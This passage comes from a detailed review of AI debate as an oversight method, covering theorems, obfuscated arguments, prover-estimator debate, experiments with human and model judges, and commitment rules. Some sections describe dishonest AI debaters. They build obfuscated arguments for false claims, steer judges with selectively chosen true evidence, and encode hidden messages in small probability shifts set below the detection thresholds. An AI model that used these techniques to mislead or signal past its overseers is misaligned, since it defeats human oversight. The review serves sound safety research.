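r = 192 × d² × ln 100

where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to the individual judgements. If the probability behind every judgement shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount.

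For K = 1, d is 150, so the margin 1/(4d) is 1/600, and r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. In the caffeine example, Alice's 75% therefore stands only if the share of raters who see a flaw is between about 74.8% and 75.2%, and the judge needs almost 20 million ratings of one study to check this.

This figure is partly due to a loose inequality in the proof. With the usual normal approximation, about 2 million ratings would give the 2% risk of error that the proof allows. The computer-checked version has different constants, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras advise readers to trust those over the paper's. But K = 1 is a favourable case. If the final answer is yes only when a hundred separate judgements all come out yes, K can be as high as 100. Since r grows with the square of K, the judge would need about 200 billion ratings at K = 100.

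The honest debaters need even more samples than the judge. For a procedure with 1,000 steps and K = 1, each has to draw about 50 million judgements per step. These come from its own predictions of what people would say, so they take computing time instead of human time, but the proof assumes that the predictions are accurate. The theorem only guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate about 65 times and taking the majority result would raise this to 95%.

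The theorem shows that the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the argument, as long as K stays the same. A practical system would need a much wider margin than 1/600, and would then need some other reason to believe that small errors don't add up to a wrong answer.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the NEXP proof, the honest debater always knows where the mistake is, but Barnes and Christiano found that real debaters often don't. They call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step.

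Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Quick tests can show that a number like this is not prime without finding any of its factors. The honest debater says that the number has smaller prime factors and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has none. In a slightly tidied version of the example, the dishonest debater chooses a number X and makes two claims: no prime factor lies below X, and none lies between X and the square root of RSA-2048. (Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root.)

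The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false but has to guess which one. If it could always tell, it could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range. When X makes the two claims equally likely to be false, the guess is right half the time, and the next split requires another guess. After ten splits, the chance that the debate is still on the false branch is 1 in 1,024, and reaching a single candidate would take about a thousand splits.

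Frozen copies don't help because the argument is unambiguous, and every copy will repeat the same two claims with the same meaning. The dishonest debater can also imitate the honest debater's complaint by saying that it can't locate the error but the proof of the primality test must contain one.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is hard and checking the proof is comparatively easy, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find factors. But the method doesn't depend on prime numbers. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both A and "if A, then F". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A isn't, so someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim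 to attack. With a slightly more careful choice of statements, the dishonest debater can support each of these claims with two more, and so on. Ten levels down there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones may be long too. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 statements before it was half written. At the most detailed level, the widest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

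The guarantees for both NEXP and PSPACE fail without an honest debater who can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computations, the judge can only trust conclusions in MA, a class that resembles NP except that the checker can use random numbers and has a limited chance of error.

| Set-up | Computing power of the debaters | What the judge can settle |
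|---|---|---|
| One adviser | Unlimited | NP |
| Plain debate | Unlimited | PSPACE |
| Debate with frozen copies | Unlimited | NEXP |
| Debate, with or without copies | Polynomial | MA |

The doubly-efficient protocols stay within the last row, but the judge has to check only a small part of the argument. They avoid obfuscation because Alice has to follow a procedure that Bob can also carry out, so she can't divide the problem in a way that hides the mistake from him. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extend them to cases where Alice proposes a solution and then defends it, which covers problems in NP and MA that depend on human judgement.

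### Probabilities instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras and colleagues, changes the second debater's job to try to recover some of what was lost. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims as before. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to say which one is false. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues there. The debaters receive rewards in every round.

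Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90%. Since those estimates leave room for one false subclaim, the estimator doesn't have to accept the conclusion. The prover can't show that an estimate is wrong, because it knows nothing about where the flaw is. If it obfuscates again by splitting one subclaim into ten parts, each part has only a 1% chance of being the false one, and the estimator can give each 99%. With q subclaims at each level, the estimator's error shrinks from about 1/q to 1/q².

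The proof relies on computational indistinguishability. Two sets of probabilities are computationally indistinguishable if nobody with the available computing power could tell them apart. The estimator therefore needs only probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the true ones.

This makes things harder for some honest provers. If a conclusion needs 100 subclaims, all of them true, a dishonest estimator can give each a probability of 99%. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, but if the doubts are independent, the probability that all 100 subclaims are true comes out at about 37%. The guarantee therefore has to assume that the honest prover has a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. An argument with several independent lines of support can be stable, but a long proof in which every step is essential is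 not.

When the assumption holds, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent has. It is uncertain how often the assumption would hold. Barnes and Christiano had reached a similar condition, concluding that debate could verify a large argument only if the argument was robust enough that a few flaws would not make it fail. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments this robust or by arguments small enough to search.

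### Winning honestly with a hidden aim

These theorems concern how a judge can reach the right verdict with little work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), from the same group, studies how much human input debate requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what else the judge learns from a debate. One of its examples is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can win by choosing true evidence that the bridge is unsafe that also points to poor maintenance. The verdict is right, and an opponent who checks each statement will find nothing false.

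In the protocol for uncertain human judgements, Alice can use her probability estimates to send a hidden message, a single yes or no that the judge doesn't need to decide the question. At each step she estimates the probability honestly, then shifts it slightly up for yes or down for no. Honest estimates also vary, so Bob has to tolerate small differences between her figure and his, and he stops the debate only when the difference reaches 1/(2d). If Alice shifts her figures by less than 1/(16d), her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it should be. But each shift makes the next entry in the record slightly more likely to go one way, and over enough steps the entries reveal the message.

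In their proof, the information disclosed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the whole message has been disclosed. For K = 1, these safe shifts can be at most 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that limit, the product reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so the proof guarantees very little disclosure in a short debate. Debaters probably have more room in ordinary language, since they can choose between entire arguments, as in the bridge example.

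Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy that lets Bob challenge the last W steps together. The judge estimates the correct probability at each of these steps from fresh human judgements, then adds up the differences between Alice's figures and the estimates. Honest errors partly cancel, so their total grows roughly with √W, while the total from a constant shift grows with W. Alice loses if the total reaches √W/(4d). With this check, an honest Alice defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shifts her figures by 1/(d√W) or more wins less than 1% of the time.

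The check requires no extra sampling from the debaters at each step, but the judge must make 192 × d² × ln(100W) judgements for every step in the window. For K = 1 and W = 100, this is about 40 million judgements per step, or 4 billion for one challenge. Even then, the guarantee covers only shifts of 1/1,500 or more, and Alice could safely use shifts just under 1/2,400. Covering shifts of that size would require a window slightly longer than 256 steps and more than 11 billion judgements.

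Alice could also raise her figures at some steps and lower them at others, in a pattern that depends on the message. The differences would then add up to roughly zero, but someone who knew the pattern could still read the message. Holland and colleagues say their guarantee limits only the strategy they studied and does not prevent a transcript from revealing information in other ways.

### When questioning makes decisions worse

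*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) presents an economic model of trials in which cross-examination makes verdicts less accurate. Two parties pay to search for evidence and then choose what to show the court. They can withhold evidence but not forge it. Sometimes there is only one piece to find, which is informative but not conclusive. At other times there is also a second piece, which settles the case. When a party shows only the first piece, the court can't tell whether the party is hiding the second.

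The opponent can then ask questions to find out whether the other party withheld evidence. In the model, no set of questions detects this perfectly. The opponent wants to win, so it chooses the questions most likely to make the other party look dishonest, and these make some honest parties look dishonest too.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the plaintiff shows only the first piece of evidence in 100 cases and is in the right in 70 of them. Without cross-examination, the court finds for the plaintiff each time and makes 30 mistakes. With cross-examination, the defendant's lawyer makes 40 of the plaintiffs look dishonest.

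| What happens | Plaintiff in the right | Plaintiff in the wrong | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions, court finds for the plaintiff | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Plaintiff passes questioning, court finds for the plaintiff | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Plaintiff fails questioning, court finds for the defendant | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The questions leave the total number of mistakes at 30, but most of them now go against plaintiffs who were in the right. The lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to lose, and can keep adding honest ones to the losers until a losing plaintiff is as likely to be right as wrong. At that point the court is undecided, and in the model an undecided court finds for the defendant.

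Cross-examination also makes the parties search less for evidence. A party has less reason to search if its opponent can undermine whatever it finds, and the opponent can rely on questions instead of finding its own evidence. The court therefore has less evidence and makes more mistakes than it would without cross-examination.

Fluet and Lanzi find that re-examination, in which a party's own lawyer asks further questions after cross-examination, partly corrects this. It helps some dishonest parties as well as honest ones, but the benefit to honest parties outweighs the harm from helping dishonest ones. For the same evidence, the court makes fewer mistakes than with no questioning. The parties still search less for evidence, so the overall effect depends on whether the better use of evidence makes up for having less of it. In an earlier working paper, *Adversarial Persuasion with Cross-Examination*,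 they concluded only that cross-examination need not improve decisions.

The model differs from AI debate in two ways. Its cross-examiner looks for withheld evidence, while frozen copies are meant to catch a debater changing what it meant. Its court also knows exactly how much to discount a failed test, which most human judges would not. But the 2019 rules gave the questioner a similar advantage by letting it pick which answer to show. Letting the other debater show some of the remaining answers would be a form of re-examination. The loss of evidence is most likely to matter when debaters have to search for sources or run tests during the debate, because a debater that already has all its evidence can't respond by searching less.

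## Experiments in which debaters are questioned or answered

Under the 2019 rules, a debater's opponent asks the questions, and a frozen copy of the debater, which knows nothing about later rounds, answers them. In the closest experiments, the judge asks the questions, and the debater can see the whole debate so far when answering. These experiments don't test frozen copies, but they do show whether a judge who knows less than the debaters benefits from questioning them.

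In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues had people debate before human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate, both with and without questions from the judge. Fleming repeated that experiment on a small scale in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, judges could question a single adviser, but those assigned to a debate only read the finished transcript.

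| Experiment | Debaters | When the judge can ask | What the debater sees when answering | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People, and GPT-4 | Debate and consultancy | Everything so far | Consultancy with questions |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Interactive debate and consultancy | Everything so far | Debate without questions |
| Fleming | GPT-4 Turbo | Interactive debate | Everything so far | Debate without questions |
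| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Consultancy only | Everything so far | The judge's answer beforehand |

### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They used science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters and chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. Each debate was between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story. Since the judges knew nothing about the stories, the probabilities they initially gave each answer were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

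Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge then wrote comments or questions, the debaters replied, and this continued until the judge chose to stop. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the system marked as genuine. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see. When the judge questioned a statement, the debater who wrote it therefore already knew how the judge had reacted to it, whereas a frozen copy of that debater would not.

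Consultancy worked in the same way, except that the single adviser had twice the space. In both conditions, the judge's score was

score = log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the correct answer scores about −0.25. A judge who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.42. Someone who stays at 50% and stops immediately scores −1.

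| Condition | Sessions | Correct verdicts | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is statistically significant (p = 0.04). Judges could ask questions in both conditions, so the difference measures the value of having an opponent. There was no debate condition without questions, so the experiment can't show what the questions contributed.

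Human consultancy is better evidence of what a judge can achieve by questioning alone. Judges asked dishonest consultants whatever they liked, for as long as they were willing to accept the small penalty, and still believed them 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed honest ones about 88% of the time. The agent score difference, calculated as for the COVID-19 debates, is then about 0.79 for consultancy and 1.66 for debate, so an opponent made lying much less worthwhile than the judge's questions alone did.

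GPT-4 was easier to catch, with judges right in 87% of sessions when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges sometimes caught it in a clumsy lie or got it to make a good case for the right answer. An honest consultant gave judges no such signal, so they always had some doubt. This shows that questions can expose a poor liar, but GPT-4 in 2023 was a much weaker opponent than a system trained to win debates would be.

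Debates also took fewer rounds. Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds. But debaters wrote more per round, and multiplying the averages gives roughly 3,600 characters per debate and 4,000 per consultancy, a difference of only about a tenth. Debates used 39% less quoted evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to quote more because the judge has no other reason to trust them, while a debater's claim gains credibility if the opponent fails to refute it.

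The team did not run the conditions at the same time. Debates began in February 2023, but the team only developed consultancy in June, and the participants changed over those months. Some of the difference might therefore come from who took part or how practised they were, although the team ran partial checks for this. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers also notes that the result covers only one kind of task.

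In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran one-turn and two-turn debates on the same collection of questions and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Debaters faced at most one refutation, and judges could not ask questions. Judges could also skim the passage for 90 seconds, so they may have relied less on the debaters. Michael and colleagues later removed the fixed length, let judges ask questions, and kept the passage hidden from them. Any of these changes could explain why their debates worked better.

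### Why judges reached wrong verdicts

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes of the error, often more than one.

| Cause | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear honest argument | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
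| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge stopped just after changing their mind | 8% | 4% |
| Question turned on a slight difference in meaning | 8% | 0% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 52% |

These percentages come from about 25 wrong verdicts in each condition, so 8% of the debates means two debates. Still, the last row helps explain why questions worked poorly in consultancy. A judge has to suspect that a damaging quotation exists to get it out of a dishonest consultant, while an opponent who has read the story can quote it.

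The table also suggests that frozen copies would have made little difference here. No category in the error analysis describes a debater changing what a statement meant. The closest is the pair of debates in which the question depended on a fine distinction. The quotations probably helped, since a debater cannot change the wording of a story. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates had no such evidence, and debaters shifting their meanings was a serious problem there. A test of frozen copies on these stories might therefore show no benefit even if the rule works well elsewhere.

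Simpler rules might have prevented some of the mistakes. In a third of the debates they judged wrongly, judges stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could reply to the argument that had persuaded them. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations.

They also warn that 84% may overstate how well the method works, because the debaters defending wrong answers may have missed some dishonest strategies or given up too easily. Transcripts can't settle this, since to identify a missed opportunity a researcher would have to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it. The missing evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong is similarly hard to interpret. More skilled honest debaters would leave out less, but the dishonest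 ones would presumably improve as well.

Khan and colleagues tested what happens when both debaters become more persuasive. They had a model write up to 32 versions of each argument and used a second model to pick the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more than the one with the wrong answer. In consultancy, the same method made judges less accurate. The debate finding is somewhat reassuring about the human result, but the debaters were models that their developers had trained to be honest, and picking the best of several arguments is a mild form of training. The results might differ for a model that had learned over thousands of debates how to mislead a particular judge.

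### Debates with and without the judge's questions

Khan and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to an ablation of questioning. They used the same collection of stories, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote both sides of each three-round debate, choosing the most persuasive of 16 versions of each argument. In the fixed form, a human judge read the finished transcript and picked an answer. In the interactive form, the judge could ask for clarification or question either debater after a round.

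Human judges were equally accurate in the two forms, at 88%. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let judges steer a debate towards what they are most unsure about. Judges were correct 78% of the time in consultancy, so having an opponent again raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.

The experiment could easily have missed a benefit of three or four percentage points, so the equal results don't show that questioning has no effect. The error counts imply about 240 verdicts for each form of debate, which gives a margin of error of roughly six points on the difference in accuracy. The margin should be wider still, because 21 judges answered the same 47 questions. But questioning probably didn't remove much more than half of the errors, since that would have raised accuracy from 88% to above 94%.

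The errors themselves suggest why the benefit was small. In 67% of wrong debates, the honest debater chose its quotations badly, often missing one that would have proved its case. A judge who hasn't read the story can't ask for a quotation they don't know about. Sometimes the debater also failed to answer: in 5% of wrong debates, the honest side had not addressed the judge's question. (These percentages cover fixed and interactive debates together, so they understate how often this happened when judges could ask.)

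An opponent would know the story and could ask better questions, but in these debates it can already quote any missing passage. Its questions would help mainly with things only the other debater can settle, such as what an ambiguous statement meant. Khan and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about cross-examination in debates where ambiguity is the main problem.

Pooling several judges' verdicts raised accuracy much more than questioning the debaters did. With up to six verdicts per question, each weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy in debates rose to between 95% and 98%. This may be because other judges outvoted a careless one, or because each question had several different debates and the honest debater argued better in some than in others.

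Several models judged transcripts of debates on a larger set of 400 questions, and each was less accurate when GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the debaters. Without this questioning, the best judge reached about 76% accuracy. In most of these tests, the judge had not written the questions put to the debaters, which may have made those questions less useful to it.

Longer transcripts may also be harder for model judges to assess. The judges did best after one or two rounds of debate, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second. This fits Elasky and Nakasako's 2026 finding that rebuttals did not help their model judges. In consultancy, by contrast, extra rounds raised accuracy because the dishonest consultant became less convincing. Khan and colleagues think the judge's repeated questions may have made it less inclined to agree with the consultant, but each round also added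 new evidence, and they did not separate the two effects.

The model judge's 54% accuracy in consultancy should also be interpreted with caution. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, this judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, which keeps accuracy close to 50%. Debate's large lead over consultancy with model judges therefore partly reflects this judge's tendency to accept what it was told when it heard only one side.

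### What 40 questions can show

Fleming ran a minimal version of Khan and colleagues' experiment with their published code. Fleming used GPT-4 Turbo in every role and did not select for more persuasive arguments. Each condition had 40 questions, and the experiment cost about $60.

| Condition | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No story and no argument | 16 | 40% |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 13 | 32.5% |
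| Consultant arguing for the right answer | 39 | 97.5% |
| Debate without questions | 33 | 82.5% |
| Debate with questions | 30 | 75% |
| Judge with the story | 34 | 85% |

The two consultancy rows average 65% (39 + 13 = 52 correct verdicts out of 80), not the 57.5% that Fleming gives. Debate still does better than consultancy, but by less than Fleming's figures suggest. The judge agreed with the consultant in 66 of those 80 sessions, nearly as often as the judge in the original experiment did.

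Debate without questions produced three more correct verdicts than debate with them. The standard error of the difference between two proportions is

√(0.825 × 0.175/40 + 0.75 × 0.25/40) ≈ 0.091

or 9.1 percentage points, which is larger than the observed difference of 7.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points in favour of questions to 25 points against them. If questions really made no difference, a gap of three verdicts or more in either direction would still appear in about 49% of experiments this size.

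Comparing the two conditions question by question would not make the difference statistically significant. Suppose both used the same 40 questions, and the judge who could not question the debaters got right everything that the judge who could question them got right, plus three more. This is the strongest evidence of a difference that the totals allow, and McNemar's test would still give a p-value of 0.25. With separate sets of debates, detecting a true difference between 82.5% and 75% would take about 460 debates per condition, according to the sample-size formula used earlier.

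Khan and colleagues found that interactive debate did no better or worse with human judges, and did worse with model judges. Fleming's judge was a model, so his result is consistent with theirs, though it adds very little evidence. Fleming, however, presents it as a departure from the original experiment, in which he says interactive debate tended to do slightly better.

### Questioning an adviser or reading a debate

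Carro and colleagues compared judges who could question one adviser with judges who could only read two debaters' arguments. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten areas of science and technology. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights, restricting an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that the idea was not viable.

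Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements over three rounds, with 100 words per turn. Each human judge saw only one debate or consultancy. Judges chose a statement and gave a confidence level both before and after it.

| Condition | Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, reading only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
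| Consultancy with questions | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

About a fifth of judges in each condition changed from the wrong answer to the right one, but consultancy also led 18 judges to abandon a correct answer, compared with only four in debate. Being able to question the adviser evidently didn't protect judges from being misled or make them suitably cautious. In the consultancy condition, their average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while their accuracy fell slightly.

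The improvement in debate is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028), but a direct comparison of the two groups is less conclusive. Debate judges happened to start ten points lower, so they had more errors to correct, and they finished about nine points higher. The margin of error on that final gap is about 15 points at these sample sizes. After debate, more than four in ten judges were still wrong.

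Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges learned something about the wider subject. Some judges read a debate on one statement and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the result for judges who answered the question they had read about, but not significantly better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues told the debaters to follow one coherent line of argument throughout, partly to stop them from exploiting ambiguous language. The researchers worried that a model trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards its opponent's position and express the same content in different words. Every debate used this instruction, so its effect is unknown. It also removed much of the behaviour that frozen copies are supposed to catch.

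The paper's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate. This is too strong, because the results for model judges were mixed. Here are six judges that were not told to hold particular beliefs.

| Model judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
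| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below 0.01 |

Most of these models already knew the answers, which left little to correct, so Carro and colleagues also gave judges a true or false general belief to start from, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. Both gains were significant. However, the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept its false belief may simply have given more weight to the first instruction.

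Claude Sonnet 4 also judged consultancies, in which it could question the consultant. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%, so asking questions did not protect this model from a dishonest consultant any better than it protected people.

Model judges have done better than people in other experiments. In the COVID-19 study, Rahman and colleagues gave models profiles that imitated the backgrounds and beliefs of particular human judges. These models reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the people. Results probably vary partly because judges have more background knowledge in some experiments than in others. A model trained on text about COVID-19 or supersonic flight can check the debaters' claims against that knowledge, while in the story experiments it depends entirely on what the debaters choose to show it.

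### Cross-examination in court

In a trial, the opposing side asks the questions, as it would under the 2019 rules. Michael and colleagues review several objections legal scholars have made to this system. Jerome Frank complained in 1949 that hostile handling of witnesses can distort the facts. Marvin Frankel argued in 1977 that the result depends on the advocates' skill and their stock of tricks. Keith Findley added in 2011 that lawyers can hold back evidence to surprise an unprepared opponent, and that American prosecutors usually have more money and better access to evidence than the defence.

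Some of these problems would be smaller in AI debate, because two copies of one model have equal skill and a long exchange between them costs far less than a long trial. The objections are also arguments about legal practice, not measurements of how often cross-examination leads to a wrong verdict. Michael and colleagues regard it as an open question whether weighing two hostile versions of the facts leads to the truth.

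Unlike debaters, witnesses also report what they remember and have no assigned answer to defend, so questioning can either fail to expose a false account or push a truthful witness into doubting an accurate one. Honest debaters could also come to doubt a correct answer if an opponent words its questions to suggest that they have made a mistake.

Frozen copies would make this danger easier to measure than it is in court, where a witness remembers their first answer and so can't be asked the same question afresh. An experimenter could save an honest debater after a correct statement, put a neutral question to 50 copies and a hostile version to another 50, and count how many in each group abandon the correct answer. If many more did so under the hostile wording, letting the opponent choose which answer to show would be dangerous for honest debaters.

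## Binding debaters to their claims

Cross-examination makes a debater commit to something only when its opponent asks about it. A binding commitment requires the debater to state a claim, definition or answer before it knows how the opponent will attack, and the judge then holds the debater to those words.

### What a debater can commit to

The simplest commitment is to a final answer. A debater who has answered "Bali" can't switch to "Hawaii" once the case for Bali looks weak, but can still change the reasons for choosing Bali. Commitments to definitions, subclaims and probabilities leave less room to change the argument, but none of them prevents it completely.

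| Commitment | When the debater makes it | What the debater can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Before the arguments begin | The reasons for it |
| Definition | Before using the term, or on first using it | Anything the definition leaves open |
| List of subclaims | At the start of each round | What the words in them mean |
| Probability | Before anyone chooses which claim to examine | The reasons for the figure |

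The timing matters because a debater who has already heard an objection can word the commitment to avoid it. For example, a dishonest debater might say that cloth masks are as "effective" as surgical ones. If it has to define "effective" before seeing any filtration figures, it must choose between a meaning that makes the claim false and one that has little to do with filtration. If it can wait for the figures, it will choose a meaning they don't contradict.

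A commitment made in advance covers only what someone thought to include. A debater may define "effective" carefully but leave "cloth mask" undefined. An opponent who can question a frozen copy of the debater can ask about whichever term turns out to matter, and the judge reads the answer only if the opponent shows it. However, an advance commitment requires only a transcript, so people can make one as easily as AI systems can, and the judge can check it by rereading the transcript.

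A third party can also set some of the definitions. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano let debaters ask a "question-definer" about a puzzle's wording. This person never saw the debate or the solution, and their answers settled what the puzzle meant, so the debaters couldn't win by reinterpreting it.

### The OpenAI format, round by round

By the end of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had reached a format that binds debaters mainly through lists of subclaims. In one puzzle, for example, an ice cube with an air bubble inside it floats in water. The water level stays the same when the ice melts, but the dishonest debater has to argue that it falls.

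Both debaters write at the same time, so neither can adapt its case to the other's. Each gives an answer and supports it with two to four subclaims, all within 250 characters. The dishonest debater might write:

- Part of the air bubble is below the waterline.
- The air escapes when the ice melts.
- The water drops to fill the space the air leaves.

Next, both debaters write objections, again at the same time and within 250 characters. They can object to one subclaim or to the way the subclaims fit together. The honest debater might object to the last subclaim by arguing that the meltwater fills that space. The dishonest debater can then cede the objection, which adds it to the argument, or challenge it.

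The next round is about one challenged objection. One debater defends the subclaim and the other defends the objection to it. Both debaters write new lists of subclaims and object to those. Barnes and colleagues had not settled how to choose among several challenged objections, so they let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test harder for the honest one.

The debate ends when it reaches a fixed number of rounds or no challenged objection remains. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it, and whoever wins that point wins the whole debate. The judge can read earlier rounds to interpret the last claim, but isn't supposed to weigh the two cases as a whole. Debaters can give any piece of text a number and refer back to it, so that a later round uses the exact words of an earlier one.

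Simultaneous writing also prevents the dishonest debater from being the only one to break the problem into parts, which had often given it an advantage in the free-form debates. Both debaters have to make a positive case, and each can attack the other's.

Judging only the last claim saves the judge a great deal of work, but it makes the result depend heavily on the earlier steps of the debate. If the debaters end on a subclaim that happens to be true, the dishonest debater wins, however bad the rest of its argument was.

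### Repairs to the format

In the ice-cube debate, the dishonest debater might defend the disputed subclaim by saying that meltwater takes up less room than ice and that escaped air takes up no room in the water. Both statements are true, but they only seem to imply that there is space left over, because part of the ice cube was above the waterline to begin with. An honest debater who has to pick one of the two statements to attack will lose.

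Barnes and Christiano therefore added a standard question to every round: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better? The honest debater can take the debate to this question and explain why two true statements don't support the conclusion. The 2019 rules already allowed objections to an argument's structure, but the standard question means debaters always have a set place to raise them.

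In the revised format, debaters also write questions and answers instead of bare claims. Each can offer a different answer to the other's questions, and the judge picks the better one. Judges no longer decide whether a claim is true, because a dishonest debater can exploit claims whose truth is unclear. For example, France has no king, so it is unclear whether "The King of France is bald" is false or merely confused.

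Another problem was how to choose the next dispute. If a coin toss decides which debater chooses, a dishonest debater can ask the same question every time it wins the toss, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score in exchange for the choice. After each round, both say whether they are willing to do so. If only one is, that debater chooses. If both are, one is selected at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

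A deduction of two points out of 100 would take 20 points from a debater that stalled ten times. It would also discourage an honest debater from pursuing an error if it expected to gain only one point by exposing it. The deduction therefore has to be small compared with the points a debater can gain by exposing errors that matter, which may be difficult when a false conclusion rests on many slight exaggerations.

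The remaining repairs deal with uncertainty. Suppose the dishonest debater's case needs both A and B to be true. The honest debater knows from other evidence that they can't both be, but not which one is false. If it simply gives each a probability of 50%, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano have debaters answer in sequence, with each answer taking the questioner's previous answers as given. The honest debater then says that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely if A is true. The probability that both are true is now

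0.5 × 0 = 0

which is what the honest debater believes. This lets it reject the combination without claiming to know where the mistake is. In an obfuscated argument with hundreds of subclaims, though, its doubt about any one of them may be too small for the judge to act on.

### Why winning is the wrong reward for probabilities

When debaters state probabilities, the debate needs a rule for scoring them. If the debater whose figure turns out closer to the truth wins, training debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to overclaim. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. Whenever the claim is true, 99.99% is closer, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

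Their solution is a proper scoring rule, a way of awarding points under which a debater gets the best average score by stating the probability it actually believes. They propose a measure based on how much evidence the outcome provides for one debater over the other. In its usual form, a debater's penalty is

−log₂ p

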